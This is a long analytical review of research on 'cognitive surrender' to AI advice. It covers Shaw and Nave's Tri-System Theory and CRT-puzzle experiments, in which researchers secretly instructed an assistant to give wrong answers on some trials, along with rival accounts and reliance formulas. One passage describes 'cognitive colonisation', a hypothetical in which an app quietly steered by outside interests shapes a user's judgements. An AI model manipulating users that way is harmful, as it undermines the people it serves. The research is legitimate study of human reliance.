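Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, object that Tri-System Theory deals mainly with consultation, in which a person has a problem, may turn to an AI, and then gives an answer. All four critics co-wrote a 2024 article on a rival account, System 0, so they are judging a competitor to their own work. Their objection is still important, because AI can shape what people see before they choose to consult it. A web search now often puts an AI-written summary above the links, and a news feed or shopping site has ranked its contents before anybody looks at them.

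System 0 is the critics' name for AI that works at this earlier stage. It learns from a user's behaviour and sorts information before System 1 or System 2 processes it. The user comes to rely on it habitually and to experience its output as her own thinking. It also determines which information deserves attention, sometimes before she has formed a question. The critics treat these features as matters of degree and do not count every AI as System 0. The zero reflects their view that AI may not think as Systems 1 and 2 do, and only sets the conditions in which people think.

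In the railcard example, System 0 might be a ticketing app that has learned that the woman likes discounts and puts the card at the top of her screen. She could then do the sum correctly without a chatbot and still never consider the advance tickets that would have saved her more, because the app did not show them. Newspaper editors also choose what people see, but the critics argue that a newspaper's influence runs one way and is fairly easy to notice, while an AI system adapts to each reader and tends to become harder to notice as people get used to it.

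Shaw and Nave's preprint partly answers the objection. In its diagram of the three systems, AI can process a stimulus before the person has started to think, and its examples include recommender systems. It also cites the 2024 article on System 0 when it describes how AI can pre-empt intuition. In principle, then, the theory covers AI that nobody has consulted. But each route in the diagram starts when a stimulus arrives, and the theory explains little about how an AI chose that stimulus over others. In the experiments, the assistant responded only when asked a question. The objection therefore counts heavily against the evidence, but less so against the theory.

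Unrequested answers may affect people much as requested ones do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. It attributes this to the mere availability of a fluent answer. If that is right, an unrequested summary above a list of links should have the same effect as a chatbot's reply. The AI got nearly all of the study's questions wrong, so the study doesn't show whether a usually reliable AI affects people in the same way.

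Ganapini and colleagues also list findings that they think fit System 0 better than its rivals. Habitual users of GPS become disoriented without it. People who accept AI suggestions in their emails find it hard to tell the suggested wording from their own. People who write with AI do not feel that they own the text, yet declare themselves its authors. An AI's bias can persist in people's judgements after they stop using the AI.

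The list is less damaging to Tri-System Theory than it looks. The critics matched the theories to studies that had already appeared, which is a much easier test than predicting a result in advance. They also read their rivals narrowly. They claim that Shaw and Nave expect people to be aware of deferring, but Shaw and Nave warn in their preprint that users may not know when or why they have deferred. The critics also claim that surrender, as the theory describes it, ends when the consultation does, but one of the theory's hybrid routes is a lasting change in intuition after repeated exposure to AI. The finding about authorship fits poorly with System 0 itself, because people who had absorbed the AI's words into their own thinking ought to feel that they owned the text.

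One prediction that belongs more clearly to System 0 is that AI can change people's judgements purely by selecting what they see, even when they have neither asked for advice nor accepted any. A researcher could test this by having an algorithm choose the options for one group and choosing them at random for another, with no assistant available to either. The researcher would also need to show that a selection tailored to each person had an effect that a fixed list did not, because position in a list influences people whoever compiled it.

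### Part of the mind, or part of the surroundings

The System 0 proposal draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 argument that the mind can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes useful facts in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. Their *parity principle* holds that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count when it happens outside. Later philosophers treated this as a matter of degree. In Richard Heersmink's version, how far a tool belongs to someone's mind depends on factors such as its reliability, how much the person trusts it, and how closely it suits that person.

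This idea and Tri-System Theory interpret automatic acceptance in opposite ways. On the first view, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts its entries automatically. If he checked every entry against another source, he would be using it as an ordinary reference book. Shaw and Nave treat automatic acceptance of a chatbot's answer as a sign that the person has lost control. Otto's case is easier, because he chose what to write down and the notebook has no purposes that differ from his.

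On the extended mind account, losing a tool that has become part of someone's mind should feel like losing an ability, while someone who had merely consulted the tool should be able to manage without it or find another source. The account is much less useful for explaining Shaw and Nave's experiments, because participants used the assistant for only a few puzzles, too briefly to develop the long, settled reliance that Otto has on his notebook.

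From this background, Ganapini and colleagues argue that Tri-System Theory undermines itself. They reason that people surrender to something other than themselves, so if they surrender to AI, it cannot be one of the systems of their own mind. The preprint does place System 3 outside the brain boundary in its diagram, and it calls the whole arrangement an "ecology", a word that can cover a person and her surroundings. Shaw was less careful in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, where he said that System 3 "brings AI into the human cognitive architecture". The critics therefore have a point about the label, but the experiments would be just as informative if Shaw and Nave had called the chatbot an adviser.

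The premise that nobody surrenders to a part of themselves is doubtful anyway. Dieters give in to cravings, and dual-process theorists have long described people who accept a hunch they could have corrected. When the critics face the same puzzle of how AI could threaten a mind it belongs to, they rely on a similar idea. They point out that people's implicit biases are their own but can still work against what they would endorse on reflection. They add that these biases are native to the brain, whereas AI joins an existing mind, much as a naturalised citizen is fully a citizen but became one by a different route. Shaw and Nave could say much the same of System 3.

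The critics worry most about a condition they call *cognitive colonisation*, in which outside parties set the direction of an AI system and the user adopts its judgements as her own. She cannot see the aim they have given it, and would reject that aim if she could. If the ticketing app earns a commission on every railcard, for example, the woman may come to feel after some years, without knowing why, that any sensible traveller carries one. The critics acknowledge that cognitive colonisation is a theoretical construct that no experiment has yet cleanly isolated.

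Another rival account places AI in people's shared surroundings instead of their individual minds. Branda coined the term *Thinkframes* in 2025 for environments where AI guides what large numbers of people attend to and how they interpret it, and Cassinadri developed the idea in 2026. In Cassinadri's version, these environments influence thinking without being part of anyone's mind. The main expected effect is that people's ideas become more alike. An experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024 fits this expectation, because help from generative AI made creative work more polished but more similar.

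Ganapini and colleagues reply that no shared environment is necessary to explain such results. If thousands of people each use a model with the same training, their work will converge even if they never read each other's. Studying people who do not use AI could help to settle this. They should drift towards the common style if the shared environment matters, because they read and hear what others have produced with AI, but stay as varied as they were if convergence comes only from individual use.

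### A confident human in place of the AI

The most serious objection to Tri-System Theory is that there is nothing new to explain. People already adopt other people's judgements as their own, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis without following the reasoning or a hurried employee goes along with a confident colleague. Philosophers call this epistemic deference. Ganapini and colleagues think Shaw and Nave's results would very likely recur if a confident human gave the same answers as the chatbot. They consider any differences in scale, speed or availability to be differences of degree, which would not justify proposing a new cognitive system.

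Downey had put a similar question to Shaw and Nave on 7 April, two months before the critics' paper. Nave answered that System 3 is special because it is easy to use, always available and never tired. He told The Capitol Forum, "Find me a human like that", and said he would choose the human. Shaw added that a chatbot can advise on almost anything, with far less friction than a doctor or lawyer, who has one field of expertise.

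As the critics say, these are differences of degree, but they may still matter a great deal. Dual-process theory is largely about effort. Without a chatbot, people either think or guess, because hardly anyone would telephone a mathematician about the price of a ball. When asking becomes easier than thinking, people who used to think may stop. That would be an important change in behaviour, and the fact that advice had become much easier to get would be enough to explain it.

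The preprint suggests a second reply. Shaw and Nave consider whether people follow the AI as a rule of thumb because they believe it is usually right. If so, people should defer less once they see its mistakes. In one experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others but still followed it more than half the time. Shaw and Nave emphasise that surrender persisted, but a defender of ordinary deference can reply that it fell sharply, as it should when people learn that their adviser makes mistakes. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

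The critics cite a 2025 study by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. They take this as a sign that AI has become part of people's minds. But the finding also creates a problem for them, because if AI influences people more than other humans do, replacing the chatbot with a human might not reproduce Shaw and Nave's results. The critics could reply that consulting AI is ordinary deference and that amplification comes from deeper integration. However, participants in an experiment have had little time to develop the habitual reliance that System 0 requires.

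A direct test would repeat Shaw and Nave's experiment with an extra group. Everyone would see the same puzzles beside an optional chat window, but in the new group a person would answer instead of an AI. That person would reply as quickly and confidently as the AI, in the same words, and would be wrong as often. Participants would also need to believe that the person and the AI were equally accurate, because it is sensible to defer more to a better source. If people followed both equally, the critics would be right that the chatbot experiments had measured deference in general. If they followed the AI more, or checked it less, the difference would need an explanation specific to AI.

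Shaw and Nave might accept the first result. If System 3 is special because it is easy to consult and always available, a human who matched it in those respects should have the same effect. But Shaw and Nave would then have little reason to define their third system as artificial.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an economics study of how people update their beliefs in response to AI recommendations, notes that a human adviser selected to match an AI is no longer a typical human adviser. Researchers can instead keep the advice the same and change only its label, as Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues did in 2022. In their data, people revised their beliefs in similar ways whether the advice was labelled as human or AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* calls this evidence suggestive. It favours the critics, but receiving fixed advice with a label is very different from conversing with an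 assistant that people can choose to consult or ignore.

Two studies from November 2026 used live conversations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some had no adviser. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

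This result can't settle the question of deference, because neither kind of adviser clearly influenced people. When the advisers did suggest an amount, the humans and the AI suggested almost the same one, about £36. No donation is correct, so nobody could make the kind of mistake that Shaw and Nave studied. The study does show that comparing AI with human advisers is difficult in practice. Only 64 per cent of the people who talked to a human believed they had talked to one, although the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone.

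Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer to the test. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two options, one of them correct. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser assigned to argue for one answer, and they could change their own answers. In the last of four experiments, the adviser was either an AI or another participant, and people learned the correct answer after each conversation. They trusted the AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and the human ones 65 per cent. A record of good advice also raised trust in AI advisers more than in human ones.

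At face value, this contradicts the prediction that a human adviser would produce the same results. But the human advisers had to make up their own arguments in a chat window, and nobody matched them to the AI for fluency or confidence. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the AI's answer, so the way an adviser argues matters. People may have trusted the AI more because it argued better, which a sufficiently articulate human could also do. The earlier experiment also gives the critics some support, because a good record did not help the conversational AI significantly more than it helped the bare statements. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may simply have been learning how much to trust a cue.

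Participants in these conversations had also committed to an answer beforehand, and they were required to talk to the adviser. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat window before thinking about the puzzle, and nobody has yet tested that setup with a human adviser.

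## The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave tested their theory in three experiments. Including a small online repeat of the first, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials, each consisting of one person answering one puzzle. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. People with access to an AI assistant did much better than unaided people when the assistant was right, and clearly worse when it was wrong. Whether they had "surrendered" depends on what they would have answered without the assistant and how they reached their answers, and the experiments measured neither directly.

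### An assistant with hidden instructions

Each participant typed answers to seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Those with AI access also had a chat window with ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could ignore it, ask it one question or talk to it for as long as they liked. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that they could even have discussed unrelated subjects, such as Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards.

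Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. They affected only what it said about the puzzle on the screen. The assistant briefly justified every answer and presented the wrong ones confidently. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, a wrong reply might say that $1.10 minus a dollar leaves ten cents. Anyone who then added up the two prices would have caught the mistake in a few seconds.

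The random switching is the main strength of the design. Because the assistant's errors were assigned at random, people's lower accuracy on those trials must come from the advice rather than from harder puzzles or weaker reasoners.

After the puzzles, participants rated their trust in AI and answered questions about their *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

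### Accuracy rose and fell with the AI

In Study 1, 359 people worked in private cubicles at a university laboratory. The 121 without an AI chat window solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. The other 238 solved 71.0 per cent when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on 54.4 per cent of trials with accurate AI and 52.8 per cent with faulty AI. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

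Nave told The Capitol Forum that the improvement with accurate AI was unsurprising, since participants had an extra source of good advice. He considers the key finding to be that participants did worse with the assistant than without it on trials where it was wrong, even though they were free to ignore it.

Shaw and Nave also report that the odds of a correct answer in Study 1 were about 14 times lower with faulty AI than with accurate AI. But participants answered correctly only a little over twice as often when the AI was right (71.0 per cent of the time, against 31.5 per cent). Odds are right answers divided by wrong ones, so these percentages give odds of about 2.4 and 0.46, a ratio of roughly five. The figure of 14 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between puzzles, which tends to produce a larger ratio.

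People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, against 65.3 for people without it. Assistant users who happened to get more faulty trials were not significantly less confident. Nave calls the combination of lower accuracy and higher confidence the "power couple" of his findings.

Part of the assisted group's extra confidence was justified, however. If the trials split evenly between accurate and faulty AI, that group solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles overall, about five points more than the unaided group. Both groups were overconfident, the unaided group by about 20 points and the assisted group by about 26.

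Study 3 measured confidence puzzle by puzzle and found a smaller difference, an average of 82.2 with the assistant available and 77.5 without it. People were about equally confident when the AI was set to be right and when it was set to be wrong. Still, each extra ten points of confidence went with 22 per cent higher odds of a correct answer.

### How many answers the AI changed

The 25-point gain and the 14-point loss in Study 1 are averages over all trials, including the many on which nobody opened the chat. If the assistant affected people only when they consulted it, the whole effect must have come from the trials on which they did. Dividing by the share of trials with the chat open gives the effect on those trials:

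gain: (71.0 − 45.8) ÷ 0.544 ≈ +46 points

loss: (31.5 − 45.8) ÷ 0.528 ≈ −27 points

Medical researchers make the same adjustment when some patients in a drug trial never take the drug. In these experiments, the adjustment rests on the assumption that an unopened chat window has no effect. That could be false, because someone might try less hard when help is available, or learn from one AI answer how to tackle the next puzzle.

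The published figures allow a rough check of this assumption. For every 100 trials with accurate AI, participants opened the chat on about 54 and followed it on about 50, giving 50 correct answers. They gave 71 correct answers in all, so the other 21 came from the 46 trials on which the chat stayed closed, an accuracy of about 45 per cent. The unaided group's accuracy was almost the same. In Study 2, people who opened the chat once or never also did about as well as people without it. Both results fit the assumption but do not prove it, since stronger reasoners could have kept the chat closed and also tried less hard.

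The adjusted loss shows that the 79.8 per cent figure overstates the AI's effect, because people often choose the same tempting wrong answer without any help. Of every 100 trials on which people open the chat and the AI is wrong, about 80 end with the AI's wrong answer. Going by the unaided group, about 54 would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. The faulty advice therefore led to about 27 wrong answers that would otherwise have been right, or roughly a third of the answers that people seemed to take from the AI.

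Evidence from other puzzles of the same type points to a similar number. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a paper that tests an AI system called Jev, reproduces results that Hagendorff and colleagues published in 2023. They gave 455 people new CRT-style puzzles to answer without help. People gave the correct answer 38 per cent of the time and the tempting one 55 per cent. If Shaw and Nave's participants were similar, consulting a faulty AI raised the share of tempting answers from about 55 to 80 per cent, an increase of 25 points. The puzzles and the people were different, so the close match with 27 is partly luck.

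That effect is still large. People would have been right on their own on about 46 of the 100 trials, but inaccurate advice led them to get 27 of those wrong, or nearly three in five. Accurate advice had an even larger effect, correcting about 46 of the 54 answers that would have been wrong.

People also missed many of the AI's correct answers, usually because they hadn't asked for them. Of every 100 trials with accurate AI, 29 ended in a wrong answer. In about four of these, the person had opened the chat and rejected correct advice, which is under-reliance in the strict sense. In the other 25, the person never opened the chat.

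### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Study 2 tested whether time pressure makes people defer more to the AI assistant. Its 485 participants, most of them online, worked on six puzzles with the assistant and one without it, placed at random in the sequence, as a baseline. Of these participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown for each puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

With a 30-second countdown, unaided accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, and accuracy with the assistant available fell from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent. Participants did not open the chat more often under the countdown. Those who opened it did not follow faulty advice more often (72.3 per cent, against 74.6 per cent without the countdown), but they followed correct advice less often (67.4 per cent, against 80.3 per cent). Perhaps some of them ran out of time, since they had to type a question, read the reply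 and enter an answer within the 30 seconds.

In the pooled data from all three studies, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points both without AI and with accurate AI. Shaw and Nave conclude that accurate AI "buffered" the effect of time pressure, which is true of the scores people reached but not of the drop in accuracy. Participants who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of the accurate-AI puzzles in 30 seconds each, far more than unaided people solved with unlimited time. These frequent users also lost less accuracy under time pressure, about nine points, but they had chosen to use the chat and may have differed from the others to begin with.

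### Pay and feedback

In Study 3, 238 of 450 online participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither the bonuses nor the feedback. As in Study 2, the assistant was unavailable for one of the seven puzzles.

With pay and feedback, participants who had opened the chat rejected faulty advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of all advice. The comparison group rejected faulty advice only slightly more often than correct advice, and that difference could have been due to chance.

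The pattern looks different when each group's accuracy is compared with its own unaided baseline. The last two columns of the table are differences between percentages that Shaw and Nave report.

| Group | No AI | Accurate AI | Faulty AI | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 14.3 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 11.7 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 16.8 | 18.7 |

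Pay and feedback raised accuracy with faulty AI by about 15 points, but raised unaided accuracy by about 22, so the loss from faulty AI was about seven points larger than in the comparison group. That difference could easily be chance, because each unaided figure in Study 3 rests on one puzzle per person. Getting better at the puzzles helps people catch the AI's errors, since someone who has worked out that the ball costs five cents can see that ten cents is wrong, whatever they think of AI. There is no sign in these figures that pay and feedback protected people in any other way.

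The same comparison counts against the claim in the preprint's abstract that accurate AI "amplified" the gains from incentives. Pooled across the studies, pay and feedback added 18.1 percentage points to unaided accuracy but only 9.8 to accuracy with accurate AI. Accuracy with accurate AI was already closer to 100 per cent and had less room to improve, but amplification would still require a larger gain.

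Participants also had little chance to learn from the assistant's mistakes. The assistant was available for six of the seven puzzles and was wrong on about half of those six. If people opened the chat about half the time, as they did in the other studies, each would have received one or two wrong answers in the whole session. Most participants kept following faulty advice, but after so few errors this is weak evidence that surrender resists correction.

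Study 3 can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but Jones and colleagues varied the feedback alone in their experiments with AI advisers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on an always-right adviser 67 per cent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

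So feedback can be enough without a bonus, at least when the adviser is never right. An adviser with a mixed record, like the one in Study 3, is harder to judge. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues found that an AI that had been right half the time could persuade people of false claims even with feedback, though only 21 participants contributed to that result.

There is less evidence on financial incentives alone, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying people for accuracy did not remove the effect of wrong advice on their willingness to admit they didn't know.

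### Which people followed wrong advice

Across the three studies, Shaw and Nave looked at the trials on which people consulted a faulty AI and classed 73.2 per cent as surrender and 19.7 per cent as offloading. The remaining 7.1 per cent were failed overrides, in which the person rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. With pay and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9 per cent and offloading rose to 37.1 per cent.

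Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. The share counted as offloading fell by about 12 points to 6.2 per cent, but surrender rose by only about four points, to 80 per cent. Most of the change came from failed overrides, in which people rejected the AI's answer but did not find the right one. These rose by about eight points to 13.8 per cent.

Trust in AI was the trait most consistently linked to following the assistant. In the pooled data, a person one standard deviation above average in trust (more trusting than roughly 84 people in 100) had more than four times the average person's odds of surrendering rather than offloading. A person one standard deviation above average in need for cognition had about half the average person's odds, and a person that far above average in fluid intelligence had just over a third.

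People who scored higher on the intelligence test may simply have been better at the puzzles. A trial counts as offloading only if the person gets the right answer, so good puzzle-solvers would have more of these trials even if they were as willing as anyone else to defer when unsure. In Study 1, people with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often and did better on faulty trials, but once they had opened the chat they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice. People in Study 1 with a stronger desire for a definite answer followed the AI more readily but were no less accurate.

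Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the assistant. In Study 3, half of them had also been told which of their answers were wrong, which could have affected their ratings. In Study 2, people who used the chat at least twice scored about a point higher on trust than those who used it less. The test of that difference has 2,269 degrees of freedom, too many for 485 participants, which suggests that the analysis counted each person once per trial. That would make the result look more certain than it is.

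*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, gives some support to the link with trust. It found that people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, but more accurate when it was right, because sceptics relied on it too little. Shaw and Nave's pooled results are consistent with this, as the AI's correctness affected accuracy more among trusting people than among others.

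Shaw and Nave also describe a "dose–response relationship", in which the accuracy of people who consulted the assistant on more puzzles followed the assistant's accuracy more closely. In medicine the phrase usually refers to doses that a researcher has assigned, but these participants chose how often to consult the assistant, so the relationship partly reflects who the heavy users were. The relationship is also almost inevitable, since people who never read the AI's answers can hardly be affected by whether those answers are right.

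### From answers to thoughts

Shaw and Nave inferred a lack of scrutiny from the answers participants gave, without measuring how closely anyone scrutinised the AI's answers. They had listed other signs to look for, including shorter justifications, but the experiments could not test that prediction because participants did not give written reasons for their puzzle answers.

Some claims about what participants experienced go further than the data. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes surrender as the moment when a person adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". But a participant who copied a number from the chat window may have known where it came from. The researchers could have asked participants afterwards whose answer they had given, though such reports can mislead, as they did when pilots remembered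 cues that had never appeared. They could also have measured the time between reading the reply and answering, or checked whether anyone asked the assistant to explain its answer.

Other researchers have since made the same inference from even less direct evidence. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines how long students spent on maths problems and how much they retained, and interprets a pattern that varied with age and supervision as "the behavioral signature" of surrender across a population. Students who accepted answers without thinking might well produce that pattern, but so might students who read each solution attentively and then skipped the practice they needed to remember it.

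In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read an AI's analysis and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. People's confidence in their answer stayed the same in 59.0 per cent of cases and rose in another 35.9 per cent. Recording a first answer shows who changed their mind and whom the AI misled, which Shaw and Nave's design cannot show for any single trial, but it also makes everyone think before seeing the advice.

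### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave set the assistant's error rate and chose its wrong answers, and neither resembled the real ChatGPT's. In Hagendorff's comparison, ChatGPT based on GPT-4 solved 96 per cent of the CRT-style puzzles and almost never gave the tempting wrong answer, while the much weaker GPT-3 gave it 80 per cent of the time. On faulty trials, participants thought they were consulting ChatGPT but got answers more typical of a model several years older.

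Accepting ChatGPT's answer may have been sensible for someone who had found it reliable on simple arithmetic. Participants did not know that the experimenters had tampered with it, whereas Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on the AI from their first conversations, apparently because they already trusted it, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was inaccurate.

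The experimenters had a practical reason to add errors. If the assistant had been wrong on only 4 per cent of trials, Study 1 would have produced about 67 faulty trials, and participants would have opened the chat on about 35 of them, too few for a precise estimate. The artificial error rate doesn't undermine the finding that wrong advice lowered accuracy on the trials where people received it, but it does mean the overall results can't show how much harm or good an assistant does in ordinary use.

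Wharton Executive Education contrasts AI, which shows few signs of doubt, with human experts, whose hesitations prompt people to question them. That may be right, but the experiments didn't test it, because no group received advice from a human or from an assistant that hedged.

### One kind of puzzle

The gap in participants' accuracy between accurate and faulty AI was similar in all three studies, in the laboratory and online. However, one team ran all three, using one kind of puzzle. Shaw and Nave, who posted the work as a preprint in January 2026, acknowledge that the CRT captures a specific form of thinking and that each participant used the assistant in only one session. With daily use, people might learn a chatbot's weaknesses or stop looking for them.

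Many people already know such puzzles. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) asked 473 adults on the recruitment platform Prolific about a four-puzzle version called the CRT2. Depending on the puzzle, 40 to 74 per cent had seen it before, compared with 5 to 32 per cent for puzzles the researchers had written. Shaw and Nave used a different set of puzzles but recruited from Prolific for Study 3 and most of Study 2. A participant who remembers the trick can reject a wrong answer without deliberating. If many did, the experiments underestimated how often people follow wrong advice on unfamiliar problems.

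The meaning of a low score on the test is also uncertain. Weatherhead and colleagues cite several studies that attribute much of the variation to skill with numbers rather than a habit of reflection. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, argues that poor performance may arise from rational processes. On either view, a person who types ten cents after reading it in the chat window hasn't necessarily stopped thinking. She may know she is weak at arithmetic, in which case asking ChatGPT was reasonable.

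Unlike most questions people bring to a chatbot, CRT puzzles have answers that almost anyone can check in seconds once they think to do so. Lack of expertise therefore can't explain most of the failures in Shaw and Nave's experiments. On questions that are harder to check, people might follow wrong advice more often, or they might take more care because more than a 20-cent bonus is at stake.

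## When following AI advice makes decisions more accurate

In Study 1 of Shaw and Nave, correct advice helped people more than incorrect advice hurt them, so an assistant that was wrong about half the time still raised their accuracy slightly. Whether advice helps depends on how often the AI is right, how often the person would have been right alone, and how well the person can tell which of them is right when they disagree. For simple tasks, a short formula combines these three quantities.

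### From reliance to accuracy

AI advice can succeed in two senses. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. *Complementarity*, which some researchers call synergy, means that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation is easy when the AI is more accurate than the person. Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) that people can then improve by following the AI every time. It is unclear why the person is needed in that case, except for ethical or legal reasons.

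To achieve complementarity, people have to tell good advice from bad. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions of two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues use to measure this. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice would score 1 on both.

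Consider a task with only two possible answers, such as judging whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. If the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. If they agree, assume that the person keeps the answer. The person's final accuracy is then

P(both right) + relative AI reliance × P(person wrong, AI right) + relative self-reliance × P(person right, AI wrong).

Suppose the person is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the person's relative AI reliance is 0.7 and their relative self-reliance is 0.5.

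| First answers | Cases in 100 | Share that end right | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 1 | 56 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 24 | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 14 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 79.8 per cent, almost ten points better than the person alone and 0.2 points worse than the AI alone. This is augmentation without complementarity, even though the person has some ability to judge the advice, switching 70 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 50 per cent when it is wrong. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would give only 75 per cent.

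To be more accurate than the AI, a person has to gain more correct answers by rejecting its wrong advice than they lose by rejecting its right advice. Here they gain 7 correct answers in 100 and lose 7.2. If they kept their own answer in 55 per cent, rather than 50 per cent, of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, their accuracy would be 80.5 per cent, slightly higher than the AI's. If they always judged correctly when to reject its advice, their accuracy would be 94 per cent.

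Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. This would happen if the examples made people switch to the AI's answer more often, whether or not it was right. Switching more often without judging the advice any better raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person and lowers it when the AI is less accurate.

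*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that about ten of its 22 experiments used these ratios, while another ten used an older method that ignores the first answer and counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. By the older method, the person in the example over-relied on 65 per cent of the wrong advice, because the count includes the six cases they would have got wrong anyway. They under-relied on only 9 per cent of the right advice. The ratios give 50 and 30 per cent for the same behaviour, so published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare unless they come from the same method.

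### Mistakes in common

People and AI systems may make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that, in research, both may depend on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. The next table changes only how many of the AI's mistakes the person also makes. It keeps the person's accuracy at 70 per cent, the AI's at 80 per cent and the reliance ratios at 0.7 and 0.5.

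| AI errors that the person shares | Person wrong, AI right (in 100) | Person right, AI wrong (in 100) | Final accuracy | Accuracy with perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 81.0% | 100% |
| 30% (independent errors) | 24 | 14 | 79.8% | 94% |
| Half | 20 | 10 | 79.0% | 90% |
| All | 10 | 0 | 77.0% | 80% |

In the bottom row, the person agrees with the AI every time it is wrong, so they never get the chance to correct it and can only reduce accuracy by rejecting its right answers. In the top row, the same person with the same reliance ratios is more accurate than the AI. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites research with a similar conclusion, that collaboration helps when the two sides have different information or make different errors.

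The final accuracies differ by only four points because the person in the example is not very good at judging advice. Someone with perfect judgement would be 20 points less accurate in the bottom row than in the top. The overlap would make no difference to someone who switched at random, since they could not exploit the AI's strengths or their own.

Shared mistakes may also change how people rely on advice, an effect the table doesn't include. Gor and colleagues found that when one AI agent repeated a trivia team's wrong answer, the team usually rejected the right answer from its other agent.

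Their trivia questions also show where the formula stops working. The questions had no fixed list of options, so a team and its agents could be wrong in different ways, and teams found the right answer in 5.5 per cent of cases where neither they nor the AI had it at first. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) distinguishes choosing between two existing answers, which is all the formula covers, from an exchange that can produce a third.

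### How accurate the AI has to be

The formula needs people's first answers, which Shaw and Nave did not collect. We can still use their results to estimate how accurate an assistant must be before people gain from having it. Let *U* be people's accuracy unaided, *A* their accuracy when the assistant is right and *F* their accuracy when it is wrong. If the assistant is right with probability *q*, people who have it should average *qA* + (1 − *q*)*F*. This equals *U* when

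*q* = (*U* − *F*) / (*A* − *F*).

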